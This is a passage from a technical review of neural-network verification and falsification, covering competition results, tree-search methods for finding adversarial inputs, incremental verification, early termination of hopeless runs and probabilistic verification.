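SuperSimple comes close to the missing comparison. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, wrote it as a baseline that runs PGD and then bound propagation, with no branch and bound. It ran without a GPU. On the 16 benchmarks where it has results, SuperSimple falsified 93% as many instances as α,β-CROWN (1,007 against 1,087) but certified only 34% as many (544 against 1,607). Together, α,β-CROWN's additions, including branch and bound, therefore matter far more for proving properties than for finding violations.

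The 93% depends heavily on SafeNLP, where both tools falsified 662 instances. Without it, SuperSimple falsified 345 instances and α,β-CROWN 425, so the share falls to 81%. The table shows the benchmarks where the leading tools or SuperSimple differed most, and three where a basic attack was enough.

| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoundnessBench | 45 | 39 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
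| Traffic signs | 36 | 22 | 1 | – | – |
| SAT ReLU | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 34 |
| ACAS Xu | 47 | 47 | 47 | 44 | 38 |
| Power grids | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | 38 | 39 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Certified training | 11 | 11 | 10 | 4 | 11 |
| CIFAR-100 | 33 | 33 | 31 | 33 | 33 |
| ReluSplitter | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |

SuperSimple's total is 80 below α,β-CROWN's, and 61 of those 80 are on two artificial benchmarks, SoundnessBench and SAT ReLU. The networks in SoundnessBench contain deliberately hidden counterexamples, which makes it a good test of a verifier but gives little evidence of how often attacks fail on ordinary networks. SAT ReLU turns random logical formulas into networks whose correct verdicts are known. Even there, tree search may not be necessary, because SobolBox, which uses sampling and optimisation without branch and bound, falsified 49 of the 50 violated instances.

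Some of the remaining gap may also come from α,β-CROWN's stronger attack. On ACAS Xu, SuperSimple missed at least five violations that α,β-CROWN found in less than half a second. So tree search probably accounts for fewer than 80 of α,β-CROWN's violations on these benchmarks. This estimate is based on differences between totals, and the two tools didn't necessarily falsify the same instances.

The traffic-sign networks are a better case for other methods. They use the sign function, which is flat everywhere except at zero, so a plain gradient gives an attack no direction. α,β-CROWN falsified 36 of the 45 instances, Vibecheck 22 and PyRAT one. The choice of method clearly matters here, but the totals aren't enough to tell whether α,β-CROWN used its tree or an attack adapted to such networks.

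An instance that is hard for a verifier isn't necessarily hard for an attack. Kaulen chose the 60 certified-training instances to cover a wide range of running times, including 18 on which α,β-CROWN had previously timed out after 1,000 seconds. SuperSimple, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each falsified 11 of the 60. α,β-CROWN also certified 27, while SuperSimple certified none. NeuralSAT falsified only four, so on this benchmark it could gain more from a better attack than from a better search order.

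Undiscovered violations could still change this conclusion. α,β-CROWN left 209 of the 3,373 main-track instances unsolved, including 77 vision-transformer instances and 40 from CIFAR-100. If any of these have violations, its attack and its tree search both missed them.

### ABONN and Oliva without an attack baseline

The main comparisons for ABONN and Oliva are with other verifiers and don't include an attack alone, so they don't show how many of the violations PGD would have found in a few seconds. If PGD would have found most of them, the new search orders would add little to a verifier that starts with an attack.

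Oliva filtered out easy violations using the first bounding pass, which tests only one input. PGD with 500 restarts is a much stronger filter, so Oliva's choice of instances doesn't show what is left for tree search after adversarial attacks have run.

In the later test, Oliva found 27 CIFAR-10 violations and α,β-CROWN found only one, which seems to suggest that attacks leave more for tree search to find. If α,β-CROWN ran its usual attack, the attack must have missed at least 26 violations that Oliva's tree search found. That would be strong evidence for Oliva, but it would differ greatly from the results for BaB-Attack, where strong attacks found 9,583 violations on four CIFAR-10 networks and tree search and local search together added 36. The networks and perturbation sizes differ, so both results could be right. Alternatively, α,β-CROWN may have run with its attack switched off or with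 very few restarts.

The 2026 competition results of ACT, whose design draws on ABONN, Oliva and BMiner, show that such search methods don't make up for a weak attack. On the nine benchmarks where both tools have results, ACT falsified 752 instances and SuperSimple falsified 960. ACT did better on ACAS Xu and SAT ReLU, but on the CORA benchmark it falsified only 4 instances, compared with 126 for SuperSimple. ACT is a separate program with its own bounds, and it's unclear which search order it used on each benchmark, so this comparison doesn't test search order.

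To test directly how much the search orders add after an attack, one could compare them again on only the violated instances where the attack finds no counterexample. Attacking all 552 ABONN and 690 Oliva instances for ten seconds each would take only about three and a half hours.

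## Can Monte Carlo tree search find violations by searching inputs directly?

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) can find violations by changing an input step by step and running the real network on the result. Researchers used it this way several years before ABONN. Each node is a partly altered input rather than a set of ReLU constraints, so the search needs neither a relaxation nor access to the network's weights. In practice, failing to find a violation doesn't prove that none exists. On images, a later best-first search found violations closer to the original input.

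### A game over image features

In *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017) treat the search as a game in which two players take turns. Player I picks a feature of the image, and player II picks pixels in that feature and brightens or darkens them. The features come from SIFT, an older computer-vision algorithm that finds distinctive spots without a neural network. In the experiments, the players cooperate, and each move by player II changes one pixel.

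A play ends when the network outputs the wrong label or when the image is more than a distance d from the original. The reward is 1 divided by the distance, so any violation within the limit earns more than any play that goes past it. For example, if distance is the number of changed pixels and d is 20, a violation five pixels away earns 0.2, and a play that goes past the limit earns less than 0.05.

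Unlike ABONN, this method relies mainly on random simulations. After adding a node's children to the tree, the program simulates random moves from each child to the end of the game, favouring strong features and the pixels near them. It uses the UCB rule to choose where to expand next. After a set time, it commits to the first move with the highest average reward and continues from there, as a game-playing program would.

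ABONN avoids averages because they can hide a single promising result, and this program has that weakness. If one simulation finds a close violation but the others after the same move end far away, the program may commit to a different move. It keeps the best violation it has found but stops searching near it.

With one minute per image, the game changed an average of 14.1 pixels to fool an MNIST network. Carlini and Wagner's gradient-based attack changed 8.5, and two versions of JSMA, which greedily changes the most influential pixels, changed 17 and 20. On CIFAR-10, the game changed an average of 9 colour values, of which each pixel has three, and Carlini and Wagner's attack changed an average of 5.8 pixels. Those 5.8 pixels correspond to between 5.8 and 17.4 colour values, so either method could have changed fewer.

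Wicker and colleagues also tested a network that had won a competition for recognising traffic lights. The search took 0.3 seconds per image and changed the network's output by altering an average of 4.85 of the 37,632 input values. It also made the network label as green all 500 images that the network had not already labelled green.

These results are alarming for the network but provide little evidence that tree search helps. On many of the traffic-light images, eight simulations were enough to find a single pixel that changed the label, and eight are too few for a tree to guide the search much. The experiments don't include random play without a tree, which might have done nearly as well.

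### From a continuous region to a grid

Testing individual images proves nothing about the images between them unless something limits how fast the network's output can change. A Lipschitz constant K provides this limit, since moving the input by a distance r changes the safety margin by at most K · r. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) uses such a constant to replace the region with a finite grid of spacing τ.

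Every input in the region is within half a cell diagonal of some grid point. If D is the full diagonal and g is the margin between the predicted label and its closest competitor, the condition at every grid point is

D ≤ 2g/K.

The margin then can't change sign between a grid point and the inputs nearest to it, so the label stays the same.

The two-neuron network from the first section, f(x) = 0.6 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 0.5) on [−1, 1], is a small example. Its slope is never steeper than 1, so K = 1. With τ = 0.1 there are 21 grid points, and the smallest value of f at these points is 0.1. The condition holds, since 0.1 ≤ 2 × 0.1. Every input is within 0.05 of a grid point, so f is at least 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05 everywhere, which proves the specification.

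A looser constant requires a finer grid. Adding the slopes of the two ReLUs, ignoring that they partly cancel, gives K = 2. The lower bound is then 0.1 − 2 × 0.05 = 0, which isn't enough for the proof. Halving the spacing to 0.05 makes the proof work again, using 41 points.

Wu and colleagues present the grid mainly as a way to approximate the distance to the nearest violation, with an error of at most D/2. But their condition almost never holds when the region contains a violation. For example, if we replace 0.6 with 0.4, f crosses zero at x = −0.1. Some grid point is within τ/2 of that crossing, so its margin is at most τ/2. The condition requires a margin of at least τ/2, so it can hold only if the crossing is exactly halfway between two grid points. A finer grid doesn't help, because both bounds shrink with τ.

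The same argument applies in higher dimensions. The theorem can therefore prove that a region is safe, but it can rarely guarantee the distance to an existing violation. It can still give a lower bound on that distance, because the condition can hold in the part of the region before the crossing.

The earlier paper by Wicker and colleagues has a gap in its version of the theorem. It measures distance by adding up the changes to all input values, and it assumes that every input is within τ/2 of a grid point. But with two input values, the centre of a grid cell differs from each corner by τ/2 in both values, so the distance is τ. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, the correct radius is 784 × τ/2, or 392τ. The later paper fixes this by using the cell diagonal.

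### Bounds from above and below

DeepGame, the tool that accompanies the later paper, tightens both an upper and a lower bound on the distance to the nearest violation. MCTS searches for violations, and the distance to the closest one found so far is the upper bound, so this bound never rises as the search continues. DeepGame samples branches with probability proportional to their UCB scores instead of always taking the branch with the highest score.

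DeepGame computes lower bounds with A*, a best-first search that opens the node with the smallest estimated total distance. This total is the distance moved so far plus an estimate of the distance still to go, g/K, where g is the margin. If the margin is 0.3 and K is 2, the nearest violation is at least 0.15 away. Once A* has checked every grid image up to a certain number of changes, no closer grid image can be a violation.

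The players can also compete. Player I then picks features to keep violations as far away as possible, while player II still tries to reach one with as small a change as possible. The result measures how much an attacker must change the image if someone else controls which part can be changed. Here the lower bound comes from alpha-beta search, which stops checking changes to a feature once it finds one that proves player I has a better option elsewhere.

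On one MNIST image, MCTS found a violation at a Euclidean distance of 2.84, while the lower bound reached only 0.012. The true minimum distance could be anywhere between these two values, which differ by a factor of 237. Each MCTS iteration typically took minutes, while A* iterations slowed from minutes to hours as the tree grew. With a fixed number of iterations, the gap between the bounds widened as the researchers allowed changes to more of the image.

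The 0.012 figure describes only grid images, unless the Lipschitz bound at the original image already covers that radius. A safe distance on the grid applies to the whole region only after subtracting half a cell diagonal, which for 784 pixels is √784 × τ/2 = 14τ. Checking every image with up to m changes of size τ gives a safe grid distance of τ√(m + 1), so the search would have to finish 196 levels before the subtraction left anything.

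For the comparison with attacks, DeepGame used A* instead of MCTS, with an enlarged distance estimate. The larger estimate gives up the lower bound, but the search reaches violations sooner. The table shows average results on MNIST and CIFAR-10. SafeCV is Wicker and colleagues' MCTS tool, and L0-TRE bounds how many pixels must change.

| Tool | Pixels changed, MNIST | Seconds, MNIST | Pixels changed, CIFAR-10 | Seconds, CIFAR-10 |
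|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGame with A* | 6.11 | 4.06 | 2.86 | 5.12 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 7.07 | 17.06 | 3.52 | 15.61 |
| L0-TRE | 10.85 | 0.17 | 2.62 | 0.25 |
| SafeCV (MCTS) | 27.96 | 12.37 | 9.19 | 26.31 |
| JSMA | 33.86 | 3.16 | 19.61 | 0.79 |

SafeCV changed more than four times as many pixels as DeepGame on MNIST and took three times as long. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search method, because DeepGame also chose its features using the network's sensitivity to each pixel. But it is consistent with the later results for ABONN and Oliva, where greedy search did about as well as MCTS.

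### Why the trees grow so fast

Each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image can go up or down, so a node can have 1,568 children. There are about 10¹⁶ sequences of five changes. Many of them lead to the same image, since five changes to different pixels can be made in 120 orders, but merging duplicates still leaves too many images to search. Even a grid with only five values per pixel has 5⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁵⁴⁸, images.

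Choosing features first makes the search try some images sooner, but it doesn't remove any from the game if the features cover the whole picture. Wicker and colleagues estimate that the game has about 1,000²⁰ (10⁶⁰) states for small images such as those in MNIST, and 50,000¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁴⁷⁰) for the larger photographs in ImageNet.

Trees of ReLU constraints also grow exponentially, but a positive lower bound on a subproblem rules out everything below it. The only comparable tool for a tree of altered images is the Lipschitz constant, which is usually too loose to rule out much.

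### Failures in control systems

Control systems can have far fewer inputs. *Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Zhang, Ernst and colleagues, 2018) looked for failures in simulated car engines, transmissions and a small robot. The systems needn't contain a neural network. A specification describes how the system should behave over time, and a margin computed from the simulator's output is negative if the system violates the specification.

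One specification for the transmission requires the car to either stay below a speed of 100 for the first 29 seconds or stay above 65 in the last second. Violating it requires accelerating to 100 and then braking hard. Hill climbing towards lower margins struggles with this because the margin of an "either/or" specification is the larger of its two parts' margins, so lowering the smaller one doesn't change the overall margin.

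The method divides the 30 seconds into five segments. At each level of the tree, it chooses one of three throttle ranges and one of five brake ranges for the next segment, which gives 15 children per node and 813,616 nodes in the full tree. Each round works as follows:

1. Follow the UCB rule down the tree to a node that still has an untried child, and add one at random.
2. Run hill climbing for 5 to 15 seconds, keeping the throttle and brake within the ranges chosen so far and leaving later segments free.
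3. Give the new node the lowest margin that hill climbing found.
4. Pass the lowest margin among the children up to each parent.

If 20 to 40 rounds don't find a failure, the method runs hill climbing for up to 300 more seconds in the most promising sequence of ranges. A second version, with "progressive widening", explores deeper levels before it has tried every child.

Zhang and colleagues tested eight specifications with three hill-climbing algorithms, ten runs each. Their results add up to violations found in 111 of 240 runs for hill climbing alone, 204 for basic MCTS and 211 for MCTS with progressive widening. Hill climbing alone had 900 seconds per run, and the MCTS versions had no more. On the speed-and-braking specification, hill climbing alone succeeded in 4 of 30 runs, and each MCTS version succeeded in 22.

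This is much better evidence for MCTS than the image results, but it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the tree search and how much from the restarts. Basic MCTS has to try all 15 children of the root before it uses the UCB rule to choose among them. Two of the three algorithms had a budget of 20 rounds, so UCB guided only the last five. Restarting hill climbing in 15 different regions may account for much of the gain. One of the hill-climbing algorithms was deterministic, so without MCTS it either succeeded in all ten runs or failed in all ten.

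Tests of the exploration constant c on the same specification are consistent with this. The success rate was 7 in 30 at c = 0.02, 19 in 30 at c = 0.2, and 20 in 30 at both 0.5 and 1. Visiting different regions clearly helped, but a search that picked regions uniformly at random might have done as well. On one engine specification, random input signals succeeded in all ten runs, while no version of MCTS or hill climbing succeeded in more than eight.

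A search for a failure needs to succeed only once, but MCTS learns from how often it wins. This more basic objection also applies to ABONN. For this reason, *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* (2018) calls putting margins into the UCT formula plausible but "questionable". It adds that UCT's deterministic balance between exploration and exploitation is often not the best one for finding failures.

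ABONN descends fairly directly from the control-system method. Zhenya Zhang, the first author of the 2018 paper, is also an author of ABONN, and Fukuda and colleagues cite the earlier work on the role of c. Both methods add the same kind of exploration bonus to a normalised margin and pass the best value up the tree. But the control-system method uses the lowest margin that hill climbing finds in a region, which is an *upper* bound on the region's minimum because a lower margin may exist. ABONN instead uses a relaxation's *lower* bound, which allows it to close a region permanently.

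### When the search finds nothing

| Search | What it proves if it finds no violation |
|---|---|
| MCTS over image features, stopped early | Nothing |
| Every grid point, with the Lipschitz condition satisfied | The whole region is safe |
| A* over the grid up to some distance | Grid images within that distance are safe |
| MCTS over control inputs | Nothing |
| ABONN, with every subproblem closed | The specification holds |

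Wicker and colleagues say that the network is safe if their algorithm finds no violation, but this holds only if the algorithm explores the full game tree on a sufficiently fine grid. In practice, they stop when the best result hasn't improved for a fixed number of iterations, such as 10 or 20. For control systems, even a complete tree wouldn't prove safety, because hill climbing tests only some of the signals in each region. Zhang and colleagues leave any guarantee about coverage to future work.

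### Input search in 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks on image classifiers often still choose an area of the image and then change it, but use simpler searches. *Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, 2025) divides the image into patches of similar pixels and uses its own search method, which raised success rates by an average of 2.1% over existing attacks. *STROKE* (2026) covers small parts of an image with rotated rectangles, adding and refining them greedily. According to *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026), attacks that see only a network's output scores commonly use random hill climbing.

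*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) is closer to the original game and treats building a perturbation as a sequence of decisions. *Adaptive Distraction* (2025) searches a tree of altered prompts for ones that make a language model answer wrongly. The paper explicitly rejects MCTS in favour of always expanding the highest-value node. Its score penalises depth to save computation, whereas ABONN's score rewards depth.

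Tree search is still used to test vehicles. Earlier researchers used MCTS to look for failures in aircraft collision-avoidance systems, and *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026) generates dangerous traffic situations using a tree search with several objectives. The automatic-transmission model from the 2018 experiments is still a benchmark. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses it as its running example, with a language model proposing the throttle and brake signals.

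## How should a time budget be spread across labels, networks and hard instances?

People who verify networks usually have many searches to run. Ruling out nine wrong labels can take nine searches, a compressed version of a network needs a new check, and a benchmark may contain hundreds of instances, some of which can't be solved within the time limit. Dividing the time well among searches can save more time than changing the order of subproblems within any one search.

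### Which wrong label to check first

An image classifier with ten labels is robust around an image if none of the nine wrong labels can score higher than the right one there. A verifier can check all nine conditions in one search, by taking the minimum of the nine score differences, or search separately for each wrong label. *Eager Falsification for Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2021) uses separate searches, starts with the label most likely to produce a violation, and stops at the first counterexample.

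Guo and colleagues found that the obvious label to start with, the one with the second-highest score on the original image, isn't always the best choice. Suppose the correct label beats "dog" by 1 and "fox" by 2. If no allowed change lowers the lead over "dog" by more than 0.5, but some change lowers the lead over "fox" by 2.5, only "fox" can produce a violation.

Guo and colleagues therefore rank the labels by "label affinity", which they estimate with symbolic interval propagation. This method passes both formulas and ranges through the network. In their example, the inputs are x in [1, 3] and y in [2, 4], two neurons compute 2x + y and x + 2y, and the output is the second minus the first. The neurons' ranges are [4, 10] and [5, 11], and subtracting these gives an output range of [−5, 7]. Subtracting the formulas instead gives y − x, whose range is only [−1, 3].

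The order in which a verifier checks labels can greatly affect its running time. Suppose one label has a violation that takes two seconds to find, and each of the other eight takes 100 seconds to rule out. Checking the label with the violation first takes 2 seconds in total, while a random order takes 402 on average. If the network is robust and every label takes 100 seconds, all orders take 900 seconds.

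Guo and colleagues added their method to four existing tools and report speedups of up to 218 times when ε is in a reasonable range. This restriction makes sense because a very small ε leaves no violations to find, and with a very large one almost any label would produce a violation quickly. The speedups are measured against the original tools, so they may come partly from splitting the problem by label.

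Finishing one label before starting the next is risky under a time limit. If the top-ranked label takes 2,000 seconds to rule out and the second has a violation that takes 50 seconds to find, a verifier with a limit of 900 seconds never reaches the second label. Giving each label 100 seconds in turn would find the violation after 150 seconds.

### Reusing the tree from an earlier network

Developers often change a network slightly after verifying it, for example by rounding its weights to 16-bit or 8-bit integers to make it smaller and faster. A normal verifier then starts its search again. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) introduced IVAN, which starts from the old network's search tree instead.

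The simplest version, called reuse, computes bounds only for the leaves of the old tree. This is sound because the leaves still cover the whole input region, whatever the new weights are. If a leaf's bound is no longer positive, the verifier splits that leaf as usual. In Ugare and colleagues' example, the old tree has nine subproblems and five leaves, so the new proof needs five bounds instead of nine.

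Like BMiner, which skips bounds along a path, reuse can avoid at most about half of the bounds in a tree. To save more, IVAN also learns which splits worked. It measures a split by how much it raised the lower bound in the half that improved less, and averages this over every place in the tree where the verifier split that neuron. If H is the splitting rule's usual score and H_obs is this average, the new score is

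αH + (1 − α)(H_obs − θ),

where α determines how much weight the usual score keeps and θ is the improvement that a split needs to count as useful.

IVAN then prunes the old tree by removing each split that improved the bound by θ or less. For each removed split, it keeps the subtree below the half whose bound was closer to the parent's and drops the other. The remaining splits still cover the whole region. In the example, pruning removes the first split and the resulting tree has three leaves, so the proof takes three bounds.

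The table shows the speedup over a verifier that starts from scratch, with the same bounds and the DeepSplit splitting rule. "Reorder" also starts from scratch but uses the new scores, and "IVAN" combines the new scores with the pruned tree.

| Network | Reuse, 16-bit | Reorder, 16-bit | IVAN, 16-bit | Reuse, 8-bit | Reorder, 8-bit | IVAN, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 2.51 | 2.71 | 4.43 | 1.07 | 1.64 | 2.02 |
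| MNIST, convolutional | 1.62 | 2.15 | 3.09 | 1.27 | 1.34 | 1.71 |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 1.02 | 1.57 | 2.52 | 1.08 | 1.53 | 1.78 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.87 | 0.75 | 1.62 | 1.53 |
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1.64 | 2.29 | 3.21 | 1.15 | 1.13 | 1.25 |

IVAN helped more after 16-bit rounding than after 8-bit rounding, which changes the weights more. After 8-bit rounding, reuse alone made the verifier slower on CIFAR-10 Wide, probably because many of the old splits no longer suited the new network.

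These figures divide one total running time by another, so a few hard instances can dominate them. On the fully connected MNIST network with 16-bit weights, one instance took 75.54 seconds from scratch and 1.73 seconds with IVAN, a speedup of 43 times. The old tree had 345 subproblems, and the pruned tree had 14 leaves to check. Another 83 instances had speedups below 1.2 times, but they took IVAN only 16 seconds in total.

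The number of bounds fell 25-fold, which explains only part of the 43-fold speedup. The average time per bound also fell, from about 0.22 to 0.12 seconds. Leaves have more neurons with fixed signs, which may make their linear programs easier to solve. This could also explain how reuse alone reached a speedup of 2.51, even though skipping the upper subproblems can't quite halve the number of bounds.

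Unlike a new search order, IVAN can speed up proofs because it changes the tree.

### Which old leaf to check first

Ugare and colleagues also prove that the old tree is enough if the change is small and affects only the last layer. Let m be the smallest lower bound among the leaves of the old proof, c the vector that computes the margin from the outputs, and η the greatest length that the last hidden layer's output can have in the relaxation. The old tree proves the new network without further splits if the size of the weight change (its Frobenius norm) is at most

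m / (‖c‖ · η).

For a margin between two labels, ‖c‖ = √2, so with m = 0.1 and η = 10 the limit is about 0.007. A leaf whose old bound was barely positive allows almost no change, so it is a natural place to look for a new violation.

*Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Olive, a separate tool from Oliva, though the teams overlap. Unlike IVAN, Olive ranks the leaves of the old tree. It uses their depth and old lower bounds, much as ABONN and Oliva do for the subproblems of a new tree. In an example on the tool's demonstration page, *Network and Specification*, one leaf has an old bound of 0.5, the smallest among leaves of the same depth. Olive checks that leaf first and immediately finds a real counterexample. IVAN needs three bounds to find it, and ordinary branch and bound needs six.

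Olive has a greedy version and a balanced one. The balanced version treats the choice of branch as a bandit problem and sometimes visits less suspicious branches, in case the old tree is a poor guide to the new network.

Zhang and colleagues tested Olive on 1,445 instances from 15 altered networks, which they made from five originals by rounding or removing weights. Olive was clearly faster than IVAN on violated instances and about equally fast on certified ones, as one would expect if the ranking changes only the order in which subproblems are searched. This supports counterexample potentiality more convincingly than ABONN's results, where an unexplained gain on certified instances made the cause uncertain.

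An attack could use the same information. If the old network had a counterexample, testing it on the new network takes a single forward pass. If the old network was safe, gradient descent could start from the inputs that minimised the relaxation in the weakest leaves. Olive's ranking is most useful for violations that both checks miss.

### Stopping runs that will time out

On a large benchmark, most of the computing time can go to instances that the verifier fails to solve. With a limit of 600 seconds per instance, α,β-CROWN failed to solve 307 of the 500 instances in a CIFAR-10 benchmark. Those 307 instances took about 51 of the 52 GPU hours.

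Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, try to recognise such instances during the run. Every 10 seconds, a classifier estimates the probability that the verifier will time out, and the run stops if this probability exceeds a threshold θ. The classifier is a random forest of 200 decision trees, trained separately for each combination of checkpoint, verifier and benchmark.

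Some of the classifier's inputs describe the instance and stay the same throughout the run:

- the safety margin on the original image
- the smallest margin that an adversarial attack found
- the bounds from before the first split
- the number of unstable neurons

Others describe the search so far:

- the number of subproblems created and the number bounded
- the share of subproblems proved
- the current global bounds
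- the depth of the tree
- the number of GPU batches and the time the last one took

For α,β-CROWN, the most useful inputs were the numbers of subproblems and the current lower bound. The number of unstable neurons was of little use. It limits how deep the tree can get, but Kaulen and colleagues suggest that the runs were too short for that limit to matter. The initial bounds and the attack's result were more useful early in a run, when there was still little information from the tree.

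De Palma and colleagues had already used early stopping in 2022, when they ended runs that seemed likely to exceed their limit of 1,800 seconds. Kaulen and colleagues measured what such a rule saves and loses. Adding up their results for α,β-CROWN on 11 benchmarks gives the following totals:

| Threshold θ | GPU hours | Instances solved | Solvable instances lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 326 | 5,785 | – |
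| 0.99 | 71 | 5,768 | 17 |
| 0.9 | 49 | 5,744 | 41 |
| 0.5 | 35 | 5,625 | 160 |

The strictest threshold cut the time spent by 78% and lost 0.3% of the solved instances. Ten of the 17 lost instances were on a single MNIST network, where α,β-CROWN had timed out on only one of 980 instances. The classifier therefore had almost no timeouts to learn from on that network, and could save little time.

Lower thresholds save much less time for each instance lost. Going from no early stopping to a threshold of 0.99 saved about 15 hours per instance lost, while going from 0.9 to 0.5 saved only seven minutes, which is less than the time limit for a single run.

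The other two verifiers, VeriNet and Oval, saved less on some benchmarks. Averaged over all verifiers and benchmarks, early stopping at 0.99 used 36% of the original time. The classifier caught 84% of the timeouts and wrongly stopped 5% of the solvable instances that were still running after 10 seconds.

These savings leave out the time needed to train the classifier, which learns from runs that continue to the full time limit. Kaulen and colleagues trained it on four-fifths of the benchmark in each test and applied it to the rest. Someone with a new network would have to run part of the benchmark in full to get training data. If a fifth of the instances were enough and the others then took 22% of their usual time, the total would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.22, or about 38% of the original time. This assumes the classifier works as well with less training data.

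### When does stopping early solve more instances?

Stopping a run early doesn't solve its instance, so it raises the number solved only if the verifier uses the saved time to solve another. Suppose a queue of 20 instances alternates between hopeless ones and ones that take 100 seconds to solve. With a limit of 600 seconds per instance, each pair takes 700 seconds. In a total budget of 2,800 seconds, the verifier gets through four pairs and solves four instances.

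Now suppose the verifier stops every hopeless run after 60 seconds, but also wrongly stops one solvable run at that point. The whole queue takes

10 × 60 + 9 × 100 + 60 = 1,560 seconds,

and the verifier solves nine instances. Under the budget of 2,800 seconds, early stopping therefore more than doubles the number solved. With 7,000 seconds, the ordinary verifier would finish the queue and solve all ten, one more than with early stopping.

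Early stopping would also be the better choice under the larger budget if the verifier paused runs instead of abandoning them. It would have 5,440 seconds left after its first pass, and the wrongly stopped instance needs 40 more. The verifier could resume the runs in which the classifier was least certain of a timeout, but it would have to store their open subproblems.

A verifier could solve even more instances within a budget by running the quickest ones first, if it could predict their running times. Kaulen and colleagues tried to predict these after 10 seconds of running. For α,β-CROWN, the rank correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.59 to 0.95 on ten benchmarks, but −0.37 on the eleventh. They conclude that the predictions don't generalise well enough for practical use. Recognising a likely timeout is easier than predicting an exact running time.

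### Estimating how often a violation occurs

Sometimes a user wants to know how often a network violates its specification, not only whether it ever does. A single counterexample doesn't show this, so the verifier has to keep searching after it finds one.

Boetius and colleagues start from a probability distribution over the inputs and compute a lower bound ℓ and an upper bound u on the probability that the specification holds. Initially, ℓ = 0 and u = 1. The method then repeats these steps:

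1. Choose a batch of open input regions and bound the margin in each from below and above.
2. If the lower bound shows that the specification holds throughout a region, add the region's probability to ℓ and close it.
3. If the upper bound shows that every input in a region violates the specification, subtract the region's probability from u and close it.
4. Split the other regions in the batch.

The two-neuron network from the first section shows how this works. With the constant 0.4, it is f(x) = 0.4 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 0.5), and we assume that x is uniformly distributed on [−1, 1]. An ordinary verifier stops at once with the counterexample x = 0. This method instead splits the range at zero. On the right half, f is −0.1 everywhere, so u falls to 0.5. The method then splits the left half at −0.5. On [−1, −0.5], f is 0.4, so ℓ rises to 0.25. Two more splits, at −0.25 and −0.125, raise ℓ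 to 0.4375, compared with the exact probability of 0.45.

The gap between u and ℓ is always the total probability of the open regions. Boetius and colleagues choose the regions with the largest probability because closing them would narrow the gap most. A search for violations might start with a region whose lower bound is −5 rather than one whose lower bound is −0.1. But if their probabilities are 0.001 and 0.3, closing the second region would narrow the gap 300 times as much.

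The order in which a verifier splits regions can even determine whether the run ends. Suppose the input range has two halves, each with a probability of 0.5 and each containing a boundary between safe and violating inputs. Each split of a region with a boundary closes one part and leaves the other open with half the region's probability. A depth-first search stays in the first half forever, so the gap never falls below 0.5. A search that always splits the most probable open region alternates between the halves and brings the gap below 0.1 after seven splits.

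This is why Boetius and colleagues' completeness proof, unlike the one for ReLU splitting, needs a condition on how the method selects regions. They show that choosing the most probable regions meets this condition. The proof also excludes borderline cases, such as when the required probability exactly equals the true one.

Some questions involve several probabilities. One fairness criterion, demographic parity, requires a disadvantaged group's acceptance rate to be at least, say, 80% of an advantaged group's. If the first rate is between 0.40 and 0.44 and the second between 0.45 and 0.60, the ratio is between 0.67 and 0.98, so the criterion may or may not hold. Narrowing the second rate to between 0.48 and 0.50 would prove that it holds, but even an exact value for the first rate wouldn't be enough. Boetius and colleagues refine all the probabilities in parallel, but a method that gave more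 time to the one with the greatest effect on the answer might finish sooner.

On a robustness problem for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, the method of Boetius and colleagues took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool, SpaceScanner. It also solved fairness problems in under a minute that another tool, FairSquare, couldn't solve in 15 minutes. The selection rule is unlikely to explain the advantage over FairSquare, since the idea for it came from that tool. A more likely reason is that Boetius and colleagues replaced FairSquare's slow logical solver with fast bound propagation on many regions at once.
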